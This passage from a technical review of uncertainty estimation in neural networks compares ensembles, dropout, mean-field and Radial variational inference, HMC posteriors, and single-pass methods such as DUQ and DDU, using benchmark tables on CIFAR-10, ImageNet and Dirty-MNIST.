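The table gives the median and upper quartile of this error across the corruptions. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes. Temperature scaling rescales a network's confidence to fit held-out data.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
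| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout matched the ensemble on typical CIFAR-10 corruptions, but the ensemble did much better on the worst ones. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

In the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary images of handwritten digits but the best by a wide margin once the images were heavily rotated or shifted. On larger problems, the team struggled to train it at all. Even for CIFAR-10, they had to restrict it to one layer in each block of the network and remove a standard normalisation step. The benchmark therefore shows that ensembles beat the variational inference that engineers could get working in 2019, which is a weaker result than beating a faithful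 approximation to the posterior.

Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the corruption increased. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed familiar and unfamiliar classes, ensembles did best, but they were still right less than 65% of the time when their confidence was 90% or more.

### Treating every weight as independent

Most variational inference for neural networks, including the version in that benchmark, uses the mean-field approximation. It gives each weight its own Gaussian and assumes that the weights are independent:

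q(ω) = N(ω₁; μ₁, σ₁²) × N(ω₂; μ₂, σ₂²) × …

Training adjusts every μ and σ to minimise the same variational objective that Gal and Ghahramani used for dropout. The independence assumption saves computation. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, and recording how each pair varies together would take about 500 billion numbers.

A model with two weights shows how the assumption can hide uncertainty. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a standard Gaussian prior on each weight. Suppose all 100 training examples have x₁ = x₂ = 1 and noise of variance 1. The data then constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. Under the exact posterior, the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.10 at the familiar input (1, 1) and 1.41 at the unfamiliar input (1, −1). The best mean-field approximation gives 0.14 at both. It cannot represent a known sum with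 an unknown difference, so it loses the higher uncertainty that would warn of an unfamiliar input.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that something similar happens in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If we hold the first layer's weights fixed, independence makes the variance of the output a plain sum:

variance = Σ Var(output weight) × (activation)² + Var(bias)

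A ReLU activation is flat and then rises, so its square only curves upwards, and a sum of such curves cannot have a hump in the middle. Correlated weights would add negative terms that could create one. Randomness in the first layer loosens the limit only slightly. If two clusters lie at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, the variance at any point between them cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the clusters. With a standard deviation of 0.1 at each cluster, the standard deviation in the gap can be at most 0.14.

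Foong and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to check whether the exact posterior also lacked the hump, in which case the approximation would not be at fault. HMC simulates a particle moving over the loss surface and records its position at intervals. The recorded weights follow the exact posterior if the simulation runs for long enough, although nobody can be certain when that is. HMC gave much higher uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters, as did a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide network, so the approximation had removed uncertainty that was present in the Bayesian model.

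### Whether depth removes the restriction

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, replied that modern networks are deep, and that depth creates the missing correlations. Suppose one layer multiplies two inputs by b₁ and b₂, and the next multiplies both results by a. The network's effective weights on the inputs are ab₁ and ab₂. Even if a, b₁ and b₂ are independent, these effective weights vary together because they share a. The paper proves that, without activation functions, three layers of independent weights can produce correlations between every pair of effective weights, and it extends part of this result to networks with activation functions. It also proves that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can in principle match any well-behaved predictive distribution. OATML summarised the work on its blog as "the bigger your model, the easier it is to be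 approximately Bayesian".

Their experiments supported this. They ran HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights, fitted a Gaussian to the samples, and measured how much accuracy it lost when they forced the weights to be independent. The loss was large in shallow networks and almost disappeared in deeper ones. On ImageNet, they tested SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through during training. For one architecture, it reached 78.6% accuracy both with and without correlations between weights.

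Farquhar and colleagues described the independent form's calibration as marginally worse, but leaving out the correlations roughly doubled the expected calibration error, from 0.020 to 0.046 in one architecture and from 0.028 to 0.057 in another. This is the error in stated confidence, which a safety argument depends on. But a comparison of two other methods favoured the independent one, at 0.029 against 0.080, so the evidence is mixed.

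Foong and colleagues accepted that deep networks can represent the right uncertainty, and proved a version of this, but found that training did not produce it. Between two clusters of data, mean-field networks were often ten times too confident, and adding layers did not help. They also started a deep network from weights that already gave high uncertainty in the gap, and further training on the variational objective removed that uncertainty. The problem therefore came at least partly from the objective itself, not just from a poor search for its minimum.

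They also showed that this affects performance in practice. Using data on naval propulsion plants, they selected 50 examples to label for each model by picking the ones with the highest variance. With one hidden layer, the mean-field network's error on a separate test set was 0.94 after training on the selected examples and 0.15 after training on randomly chosen ones, so selecting by its uncertainty was worse than selecting at random. With four layers the errors were 0.31 and 0.32, so selection made almost no difference. The Gaussian process's error with selected examples was about a third of its error with random ones.

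Farquhar's later thesis brought the two sides closer. In its illustration, a three-layer mean-field network showed substantial uncertainty between clusters, though less than HMC. Farquhar acknowledges that the thesis proves near-optimal distributions exist but does not show that variational inference finds them. An older method may offer a remedy that takes less computation. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reported that a linearised Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, did far better between clusters than mean-field inference, though it scales less well.

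### Radial networks

If deep networks can tolerate the independence assumption, mean-field inference must train badly at scale for some other reason. Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, attributed the problem to the geometry of Gaussians in many dimensions. Each weight in a random draw differs slightly from its mean, and over D weights with standard deviation σ, these differences add up to a distance of about σ√D. In a layer with 2.4 million weights and a σ of 0.1, practically every draw lands about 155 units from the mean, on a thin shell known as a "soap bubble".

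Draws from opposite sides of the bubble are very different networks, so their gradients conflict. In one large layer, this gradient noise rose sharply once σ passed about 0.3, while the KL term of the objective pulls σ towards 1. In an example run, accuracy on the training data began to fall after about 150 epochs.

A Radial network changes how it draws the weights of each layer:

w = μ + σ · (ε / ‖ε‖) · r

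Here ε is Gaussian noise for the whole layer. Dividing it by its length ‖ε‖ leaves only a random direction. A single Gaussian number r sets the distance from the mean, so the typical distance no longer grows with the number of weights.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of retinas. They measured AUROC on all the images, and again after referring the 30% with the least confident predictions to an expert.

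| Method | AUROC, all images | AUROC, 30% referred | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.930 | 0.951 | 5.6 |
| Mean-field | 0.636 | 0.626 | 16.0 |
| Mean-field with ad hoc adjustments | 0.939 | 0.964 | 16.0 |
| Radial network | 0.943 | 0.968 | 16.2 |
| Ensemble of three ordinary networks | 0.939 | 0.972 | 16.8 |
| Ensemble of three Radial networks | 0.945 | 0.981 | 48.6 |

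The Radial network fixed a fault in mean-field training. It was also less sensitive to training settings: when these were chosen at random, 39% of Radial networks barely beat guessing, compared with 82% of mean-field ones. The paper's claim to outperform deep ensembles holds only in part for a single Radial network, which did better on the full set of images but worse after referral, where the quality of the uncertainty matters. The deep ensemble had three times as many parameters but took about the same time to train. Only an ensemble of Radial networks outperformed the deep ensemble throughout, and it took three times as long to train.

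The Radial posterior was also designed to serve as the prior for a later round of learning, which it can do at least in principle. Dropout and ensembles cannot, because they assign zero probability to all but a finite set of weights. The experiment meant to demonstrate a Radial posterior in this role omitted a term from the loss, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged in the paper.

### What "close to the posterior" means

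The exchange with Foong and colleagues was partly about how to judge an approximation. Farquhar argues in his thesis that no single measure of closeness to the posterior is the correct one. Suppose a posterior has two equally high peaks. The KL divergence that variational inference minimises favours an approximation that sits on one peak and ignores the other. If the two distributions in the formula are swapped, the divergence favours an approximation that covers both peaks and the valley between them. Researchers can also measure distance between weights, functions or predictions, and each choice may rank approximations differently.

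Farquhar therefore judges an approximation by its usefulness in decisions, which he measures as expected utility, or average payoff. This requires specifying which decisions matter and what data the model will be used on. He assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and argues that even a Bayesian needs some assumption of this kind.

That standard is sensible for most engineering, but it fits the original safety argument poorly. The cat on the dog-breed website matters because it breaks the assumption that inputs will be familiar. Two approximations could have the same expected utility on photographs of dogs and behave quite differently on the cat. A safety test therefore has to include unfamiliar inputs, and its designers have to guess which kinds will turn up.

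### Cold posteriors and very long sampling runs

Defenders of Bayesian methods could still say that the approximations were failing and the posterior itself was sound. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) challenged this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*. They sampled weights for an image classifier and a text classifier from a modified posterior:

p_T(ω | D) ∝ [p(D | ω) p(ω)]^(1/T)

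A "temperature" of 1 gives the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature concentrates it on the best-fitting weights, as though the data contained more evidence than they do. If two settings of the weights have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.1 changes these to 0.98 and 0.02. Exact Bayesian inference with a suitable model should predict best at a temperature of 1. Wenzel and colleagues found that predictions improved markedly at temperatures well below 1, which is known as the cold posterior effect. At 1, predictions were worse than those of a single conventionally trained network. They judged their sampling accurate enough and suspected that the prior was at fault, so by their account a better approximation would only have come closer to a bad posterior.

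For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 specialised chips, and their longest experiment took more than 60 million passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. On familiar data, the resulting posterior predicted better than both conventional training and deep ensembles, without needing a low temperature. They traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which adds flipped and cropped copies of training images that the usual likelihood does not account for. Deep ensembles have no Bayesian derivation, but their predictions were closer to those of HMC than mean-field predictions were.

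On corrupted images, however, the HMC posterior did badly, often worse than a single ordinary network. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a follow-up by Izmailov and other colleagues, explained why. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every training example. The weights attached to them never affect the fit, so they are as random under the posterior as under the prior. When noise brightens those pixels in a test image, the random weights distort the prediction. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the same weights to zero, so the noise has no effect.

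This result counts against the idea that a more faithful posterior is automatically safer. The posterior correctly reflects the lack of information about corner pixels in the data. But a person can still read the digit when those pixels are noisy, and the useful response is to ignore the noise. Defenders of the idea can fairly answer that the prior is at fault, since nobody believes that the corner of an image should matter as much as its centre. The problem is then to choose a better prior over millions of weights, and few people can say what such a prior implies.

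Ensembles handle unconstrained weights in a third way. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* analyses networks trained until they fit the data exactly and derives the variance of the ensemble at an input x as

α² ‖P x‖²

where P x is the part of the input that lies in directions absent from the training data, and α is the size of the random starting weights. Training never changes the weights in those directions, so the members of the ensemble disagree there only because they started differently. Doubling α quadruples the variance, although the model knows exactly as much as before. In this simple setting the ranking of inputs survives, so the ensemble could still choose which cases to refer. The absolute size of the disagreement means little.

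### Larger networks and shrinking disagreement

Part of an ensemble's advantage may simply be its size. Ovadia and colleagues had tested this by doubling the width of a single network, which did not improve its calibration under medium or heavy corruption. But *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), by Abe and colleagues, found that a larger single network that was as accurate as an ensemble on ordinary data also matched its uncertainty estimates and robustness to shift. The diversity of the ensemble's members contributed little to detecting unfamiliar inputs. If one large network does as well, the benefit does not come from disagreement among the members. Abe and colleagues still considered ensembles a practical way to get these improvements, since anyone can train several copies of an existing network.

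Ensemble members also seem to disagree less as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that measured epistemic uncertainty collapses in larger models, from simple networks up to Vision Transformers, a widely used type of image model. He suggests this happens because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. In the earlier example, half the models give 99% to dog and half give 99% to cat, for a BALD score of 0.637. If each ensemble member is instead the average of 100 such models, nearly every member gives close to 50/50, so the members agree and the BALD score falls to about 0.005.

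Predictive entropy stays at 0.693 throughout, so an alarm based on total uncertainty would still go off, but one based on the BALD score would not, because the ignorance now appears in the formula's aleatoric term. Kirsch was able to recover the lost signal by splitting large networks back into varied sub-models, which supports his explanation. A low BALD score from a large model therefore does not reliably indicate low epistemic uncertainty.

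Sampling from the posterior has become more practical, at least for small networks. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) reports that samplers work well when a network has many more weights than it needs, and that they recover more varied functions as ReLU networks get wider. One reason is that wider networks are less likely to have every hidden unit output zero, which makes the gradient vanish and can leave the sampler stuck. In the simplest case, the chance of this is one in eight with three hidden units and about one in a thousand with ten. Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, sped up sampling by using the fact that good weights lie along low-dimensional surfaces. Even so, *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls sampling in general a formidable task, because a sampler can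 take exponentially long to leave one region of the loss surface. Sampling was feasible at the modest scale of that paper's experiments.

The finding that wider networks give samplers more variety is compatible with Kirsch's, because it concerns how much of the posterior a sampler reaches, while Kirsch's concerns how far separately trained networks differ. For most users, only training separate networks is practical, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rank deep ensembles as the gold standard in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the training, storage and computation of a single one.

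## Estimating uncertainty in a single pass

An ensemble of five networks may suit a hospital that processes its scans overnight, but it is much less suitable for a car. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. If one network takes 10 milliseconds, five run one after another take 50, and ten passes of MC dropout take 100. Running them in parallel requires several times the hardware, which a phone or a small robot may not have. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights take less computation, but Gillis and Trappenberg cite recent evidence that in one such scheme, BatchEnsemble, the members compute almost the same function, so their predictions would differ little.

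Single-pass methods measure distance instead of disagreement. The last hidden layer of a network turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. If a new photograph's features lie far from those of every training photograph, the training data provides little evidence about it, and one pass is enough to measure this. This requires a "distance-aware" network, in which inputs that differ from the training data also have different features, and ordinary training does not reliably produce one.

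### Distance to a class centroid

At OATML, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, proposed deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). It has no softmax layer. Each class c has a centroid e_c, a point that represents the typical features of that class, and a weight matrix W_c that maps an input's features f(x) into the same space. A radial kernel measures how close the two are:

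K_c(x) = exp( −‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ² )

Here n is the number of entries in the centroid, and the length scale σ sets how quickly the kernel value falls with distance. The image experiments used a σ of 0.1. With that σ, the kernel value is 0.98 if every entry differs from the centroid's by 0.02, 0.61 if the difference is 0.1, and 0.01 if it is 0.3.

DUQ predicts the class with the highest kernel value and uses that value as its certainty. Unlike softmax outputs, kernel values don't have to add up to one, so a cat photo on the dog-breed website can score close to zero for every breed.

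Training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with y_c equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others:

loss = −Σ [ y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c) ]

This pulls an example's features towards its own centroid and pushes them away from the rest. Researchers had tried radial networks on images in the 1990s and soon abandoned them, because the gradients faded and the centroids were unstable. The yes-or-no loss deals with the gradients. To stabilise the centroids, DUQ calculates them as moving averages. After each batch of training examples it updates a running count N_c and a running sum m_c:

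N_c ← γ N_c + (1 − γ) × (number of class-c examples in the batch)

m_c ← γ m_c + (1 − γ) × (sum of W_c f(x) over those examples)

e_c = m_c / N_c

With γ at 0.999, a typical batch moves a centroid about 0.1% of the way towards that batch's average. The loss would still drive the centroids further apart with every batch, so DUQ also needs weight decay. With these changes, DUQ reached 92.4% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, matching a softmax network.

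### Feature collapse

This loss does not control the features of inputs absent from the training data. Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same internal features as familiar ones. Suppose a network distinguishes huskies from poodles by their ears and coats and discards everything else. It may then map a grey cat with pointed ears to the husky centroid, giving a kernel value near 1. Collapse need not reduce accuracy on dogs and can even raise it, since a classifier benefits from ignoring differences that do not affect the label.

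To counter this, van Amersfoort and colleagues added a penalty on the gradient of the summed kernel values, which measures how fast the output changes as the input changes:

two-sided penalty = λ ( ‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1 )²

A one-sided penalty, λ max(0, ‖∇ₓ Σ K_c‖² − 1), applies only when the output changes too fast. It enforces smoothness but cannot prevent collapse, because a function that collapses every input to the same output has a penalty of zero. The two-sided penalty for that function is λ, so training with it favours outputs that remain sensitive to the input.

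Even the two-sided penalty can still let distinct inputs collapse together. With two input coordinates, a function that returns the first and ignores the second has a gradient of length exactly 1, so it incurs no penalty, yet it gives the same output for inputs that differ only in the second coordinate. The paper acknowledges that the penalty has no effect in such directions and calls its own explanation speculative, so the evidence for the penalty is experimental.

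### Two moons and two pairs of image datasets

The first experiment used "two moons", a standard toy problem in which two classes of points form interlocking crescents. With the two-sided penalty, DUQ was certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the space between them. Without a penalty, or with the one-sided version, regions of high certainty extended far beyond the data. A deep ensemble was uncertain only along a diagonal line between the classes and confident at any distance on either side. The problem was so simple that the ensemble's members all learned nearly the same line despite their different random starts.

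DUQ's good result depended on a small length scale. Accuracy on the two moons dataset didn't help in choosing it, because accuracy hardly changed with the length scale. An engineer can see which length scale works from a two-dimensional plot, but has no such plot for photographs.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues measured how well each method's uncertainty separated familiar test images from images in a second, unfamiliar dataset. For models trained on FashionMNIST, they used MNIST's handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, and for models trained on CIFAR-10, they used house numbers from the Street View House Numbers dataset (SVHN). The table gives the AUROC.

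| Method | FashionMNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.843 | 0.906 |
| DUQ without gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.861 |
| DUQ with gradient penalty | 0.955 | 0.927 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.861 | 0.933 |
| Generative model | 0.994 | 0.930 |

The penalty did little on the first pair, where measuring distance to a centroid accounted for nearly all the improvement. On the second pair it was essential, since DUQ without it did worse than an ordinary softmax network. The penalty also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%. The generative model, which learns what the training images look like, was the best detector on clothing, but it takes more computation to train and cannot be used to predict whether the classifier will label a familiar image correctly.

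Choosing λ is difficult because engineers cannot tune a detector on the unfamiliar inputs it will meet in use, such as scans of a disease doctors have yet to encounter. For FashionMNIST, the team tuned λ on a third dataset of unfamiliar images. For CIFAR-10, they chose the λ whose uncertainty estimates best identified the network's mistakes on held-out familiar images. They preferred the second method because it requires no unfamiliar images.

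DUQ needs about as much computation as an ensemble of five networks during training, but less afterwards. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 103 seconds for DUQ with the gradient penalty, 105 seconds for the ensemble and 21 seconds for a softmax network. Once trained, DUQ was about four times faster than the ensemble and 25% slower than the softmax network.

### Preserving distances in a deep network

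A gradient penalty is slow and can make training unstable. Liu and colleagues' spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP, 2020) constrains the weights directly instead. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows as features move away from the training data, making the network less confident there. OATML's Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE, 2021) also uses deep kernel learning to put a Gaussian process on distance-aware features, and it predicts numerical values as well as classes.

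Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether these special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU, keeps the ordinary softmax layer and concentrates on the features. The aim is for the map f from inputs to features to be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for some positive constants a and b, and for every pair of inputs,

a · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ b · d(x₁, x₂)

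where d is a distance between inputs or between features. The upper limit is smoothness. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, because two different inputs can never have identical features.

DDU is designed to meet this condition by combining residual connections with spectral normalisation. In a residual network, each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x and passes on x + g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector, scaling the matrix down when it exceeds the limit. If g changes by at most L times as much as its input, and L is below 1, one block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L.

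The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With L at 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth or stretch it 58 times. In one experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit for each layer to 3, chosen by cross-validation. L can then exceed 1, which makes the lower limit negative, so this simple argument no longer rules out a distance shrinking to zero, though they also cite a separate mathematical analysis in support of spectral normalisation.

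Two smaller changes preserve more of the input. The shortcut in a standard residual network keeps only the top-left value from each two-by-two patch when it shrinks an image. DDU averages all four values. It also multiplies negative activations by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero as ReLU does.

### Density and entropy as separate scores

After training, DDU passes the training set through the finished network once. For each class it calculates the mean and covariance of the features, which define a Gaussian, and the class's share of the examples. The density of a new input with features z is the weighted sum

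q(z) = Σ q(z | class) × q(class)

Low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty. If the density is high enough for the input to count as familiar, the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty. Fitting the Gaussians requires no unfamiliar examples. The paper suggests setting the threshold from the densities of the training data.

A one-dimensional example shows why DDU needs both scores. Suppose two equally common classes have features centred on −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the softmax layer has learned the correct class probabilities.

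| Feature value | Density | Softmax entropy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.003 | Familiar and clear |
| 0 | 0.054 | 0.693 | Familiar but ambiguous |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | almost 0 | Unfamiliar |

The unfamiliar input would seem the safest of the three if judged by entropy alone. The ambiguous input has about a quarter of the density of the clear one, but both have a far higher density than the unfamiliar input.

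DUQ's single score cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. An input halfway between two centroids, differing from each by 0.3 in every entry, has a kernel value of 0.01 for both classes, and so does an input that is the same distance from every centroid. DUQ can express ambiguity by moving the two centroids closer together, but van Amersfoort and colleagues had no formal way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

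Mukhoti and colleagues also proved that softmax entropy from one network can rank inputs incorrectly by epistemic uncertainty. Two inputs can have the same predictive entropy under an ensemble but different BALD scores, which measure how much the members' predictions differ. The members' average entropy equals the predictive entropy minus the BALD score, so it is lower on the input with the higher score. At least one member, used alone, would therefore be more confident about the input on which the ensemble has more epistemic uncertainty.

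### DDU against the ensemble

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet, a large residual network, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over 25 runs. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet contain photographs of other objects, so they are harder to distinguish from CIFAR-10 than house numbers are. The ensemble's score here is its predictive entropy.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny-ImageNet |
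|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched the ensemble on SVHN using one network instead of five, but the ensemble did better on CIFAR-100 and had higher accuracy. DUQ did worse than plain softmax entropy on all three datasets. In its own paper, DUQ had beaten a single softmax network on SVHN, but that network was smaller and scored only 0.906. Much of DUQ's advantage disappeared when the baseline improved.

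Removing DDU's components one at a time gives a rough idea of what each contributes. On SVHN, the score fell from 0.979 to 0.961 without spectral normalisation, and to 0.941 when the normalised network used softmax entropy instead of density. With VGG-16, an older architecture without residual connections, density reached only about 0.90 with or without normalisation, while an ensemble of five VGG-16 networks scored 0.928. Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that sensitivity, which residual connections provide, matters more than smoothness. But VGG-16 also differs from a Wide-ResNet in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of residual connections.

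They also trained networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs selected to mislead ImageNet classifiers. DDU scored 0.594 with one residual network and 0.632 with a wider one, beating ensembles of three networks, whose best scores were 0.555 and 0.580. None of these scores is high enough to be much use in deciding which images to send to a person.

### Dirty-MNIST

Standard image benchmarks contain few ambiguous images, which hides the problems caused by confusing ambiguity with unfamiliarity. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore built Dirty-MNIST, half of which is ordinary MNIST. For the other half, they used a generative model to blend pairs of digits into images with several plausible labels. They trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST and tested whether each could distinguish images in that dataset from FashionMNIST's images of clothing.

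| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small, older design) | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| Residual network with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy did about equally badly in all three networks, because a shirt could get any entropy and many shirts had entropy similar to that of ambiguous digits. Feature density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, but only in the network designed to prevent feature collapse. In LeNet, many items of clothing had feature densities as high as those of real digits.

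The same confusion matters when a model selects examples for people to label. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. DDU, which selected by density, reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled examples, while selection by softmax entropy never exceeded about 50%.

Training on larger portions of Dirty-MNIST raised the density and left softmax entropy roughly constant. This is the expected result if higher density indicates lower epistemic uncertainty and entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, because more data should reduce only the former. Dropout with a fixed rate fails this test. But a Gaussian's density always integrates to one, so once its mean and covariance have settled, more data of the same kind leaves the density unchanged. A density score can therefore show that a region is new, but not whether the model has trained on a thousand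 similar examples or a million.

Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, derived a score that does depend on the amount of data. They estimate the label probabilities at x by averaging over nearby training examples in feature space, and their epistemic uncertainty is proportional to the standard deviation of that estimate:

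τ(x) = √( C σ²(x) / (N p(x)) )

N is the number of training examples, p(x) is their density near x, σ²(x) is the variance of the labels there, and C is a constant. If everything else is fixed, quadrupling the number of examples halves the uncertainty.

Their main objection to DDU is that it models each class's features as a Gaussian, though the features need not follow one, particularly when labelled data are scarce. On the two moons dataset with 2,000 points, the two methods gave similar results. With 200 points, DDU's scores became rough and missed the unreliable region between the classes. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it set DDU's epistemic score against the rival method's total uncertainty, and DDU uses a separate measure, softmax entropy, to flag the boundary between classes. The roughness is a more serious problem, because epistemic uncertainty matters most when data are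 scarce.

### Features that a good classifier should ignore

Distance awareness also has a drawback that better engineering cannot remove. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrated it with two input features, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard bell curve. The label depends only on whether x₁ is positive, apart from occasional noise, so the best classifier ignores x₂. The classifier then receives an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1,000.

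If x₂ is a medical measurement, the value is alarming and a doctor should see the case, but if x₂ is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. The training data are identical in both situations, so no method can learn the appropriate response from them. A distance-aware network flags the input in both situations, while an ordinary classifier may flag it in neither. The noisy corner pixels that caused errors in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior's predictions pose the same problem.

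Designers can supply some of the missing knowledge, for example by using convolutional layers, which make a network respond similarly to an object wherever it appears in the image. But forcing a network to respond to every other change makes accurate classification harder, which is consistent with the accuracy DUQ lost on CIFAR-10.

### Calibration under shift

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested single-pass methods on inputs that drift gradually away from the training data, and extended them to labelling every pixel of an image. The methods scaled to realistic vision tasks and detected unfamiliar inputs well, but their poor calibration as inputs drifted undermined their practical use.

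One reason to expect this is that DDU measures familiarity as a density, and a density of 10⁻¹⁵ does not translate directly into a probability of error. Any probability has to come from the softmax layer of a single network, which engineers can calibrate on familiar data with temperature scaling. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that temperature scaling loses much of its benefit as images become more corrupted. DDU can therefore rank scans by how familiar they are, but it cannot reliably estimate the risk of error for an unfamiliar one.

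### Larger datasets and later rankings

DUQ has proved hard to train on problems with many classes. Mukhoti and colleagues could not get it to converge on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) left it out of the ImageNet results in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* because of memory and stability problems. DUQ's use of a separate matrix for each class probably contributes to the memory problem. At the size used for CIFAR-10, each matrix has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need about 262 million weights in the last layer alone.

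DDU runs on ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues ranked it last of 18 methods at distinguishing clean photographs from mildly corrupted ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. The top method, Mahalanobis, also fits Gaussians to features, but it was tuned on the same corruptions used in the test, and it lost its lead when the corruption became one level more severe. Most of the evidence for DUQ and DDU comes from CIFAR-10 and smaller datasets, and Mucsányi and colleagues found that for nine of their 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 poorly predicted the ranking on ImageNet.

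A corrupted photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a low score on that test may matter less than it seems to. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) instead used images of new things in *probly*, a software package with a benchmark of 23 methods. The benchmark has "near" datasets, which resemble the training data, and "far" datasets, which do not. There is a separate dispute over whether detecting unfamiliar inputs measures epistemic uncertainty at all.

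| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single softmax network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | not run | not run |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

On CIFAR-10, DDU again performed about as well as an ensemble, this time of ten networks. DUQ and SNGP did worse than the plain network in every test that included them, which is hard to reconcile with Gillis and Trappenberg's judgement that SNGP matches a deep ensemble. Methods that represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions scored highest in the benchmark, and the best of these on CIFAR-10 also train several networks.

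DDU is weakest in the near column for ImageNet, where it scored almost 0.10 below an ordinary network. Near cases include a photo of a cat submitted to a dog-breed website and a scan of a rare disease that resembles a common one.

The size of ImageNet may be part of the explanation. The residual network in this test produces 2,048 features, but each class has only about 1,300 training images. That is too few to determine a full covariance matrix, so the fitted Gaussian is unreliable in hundreds of directions. Both benchmarks also started from pretrained networks without spectral normalisation, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks for 90 epochs. Training from scratch might restore some of DDU's performance, but it would mean giving up the pretrained networks that most engineers now start from.

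## Choosing which data to label

The benchmarks for single-pass methods test whether a network gives unfamiliar images higher uncertainty than familiar ones. A network can do well by reacting to anything unusual about an image, even if learning the image's label would not improve it. If epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, a more direct test is to label the images the model is uncertain about, retrain it with those labels, and see whether it improves.

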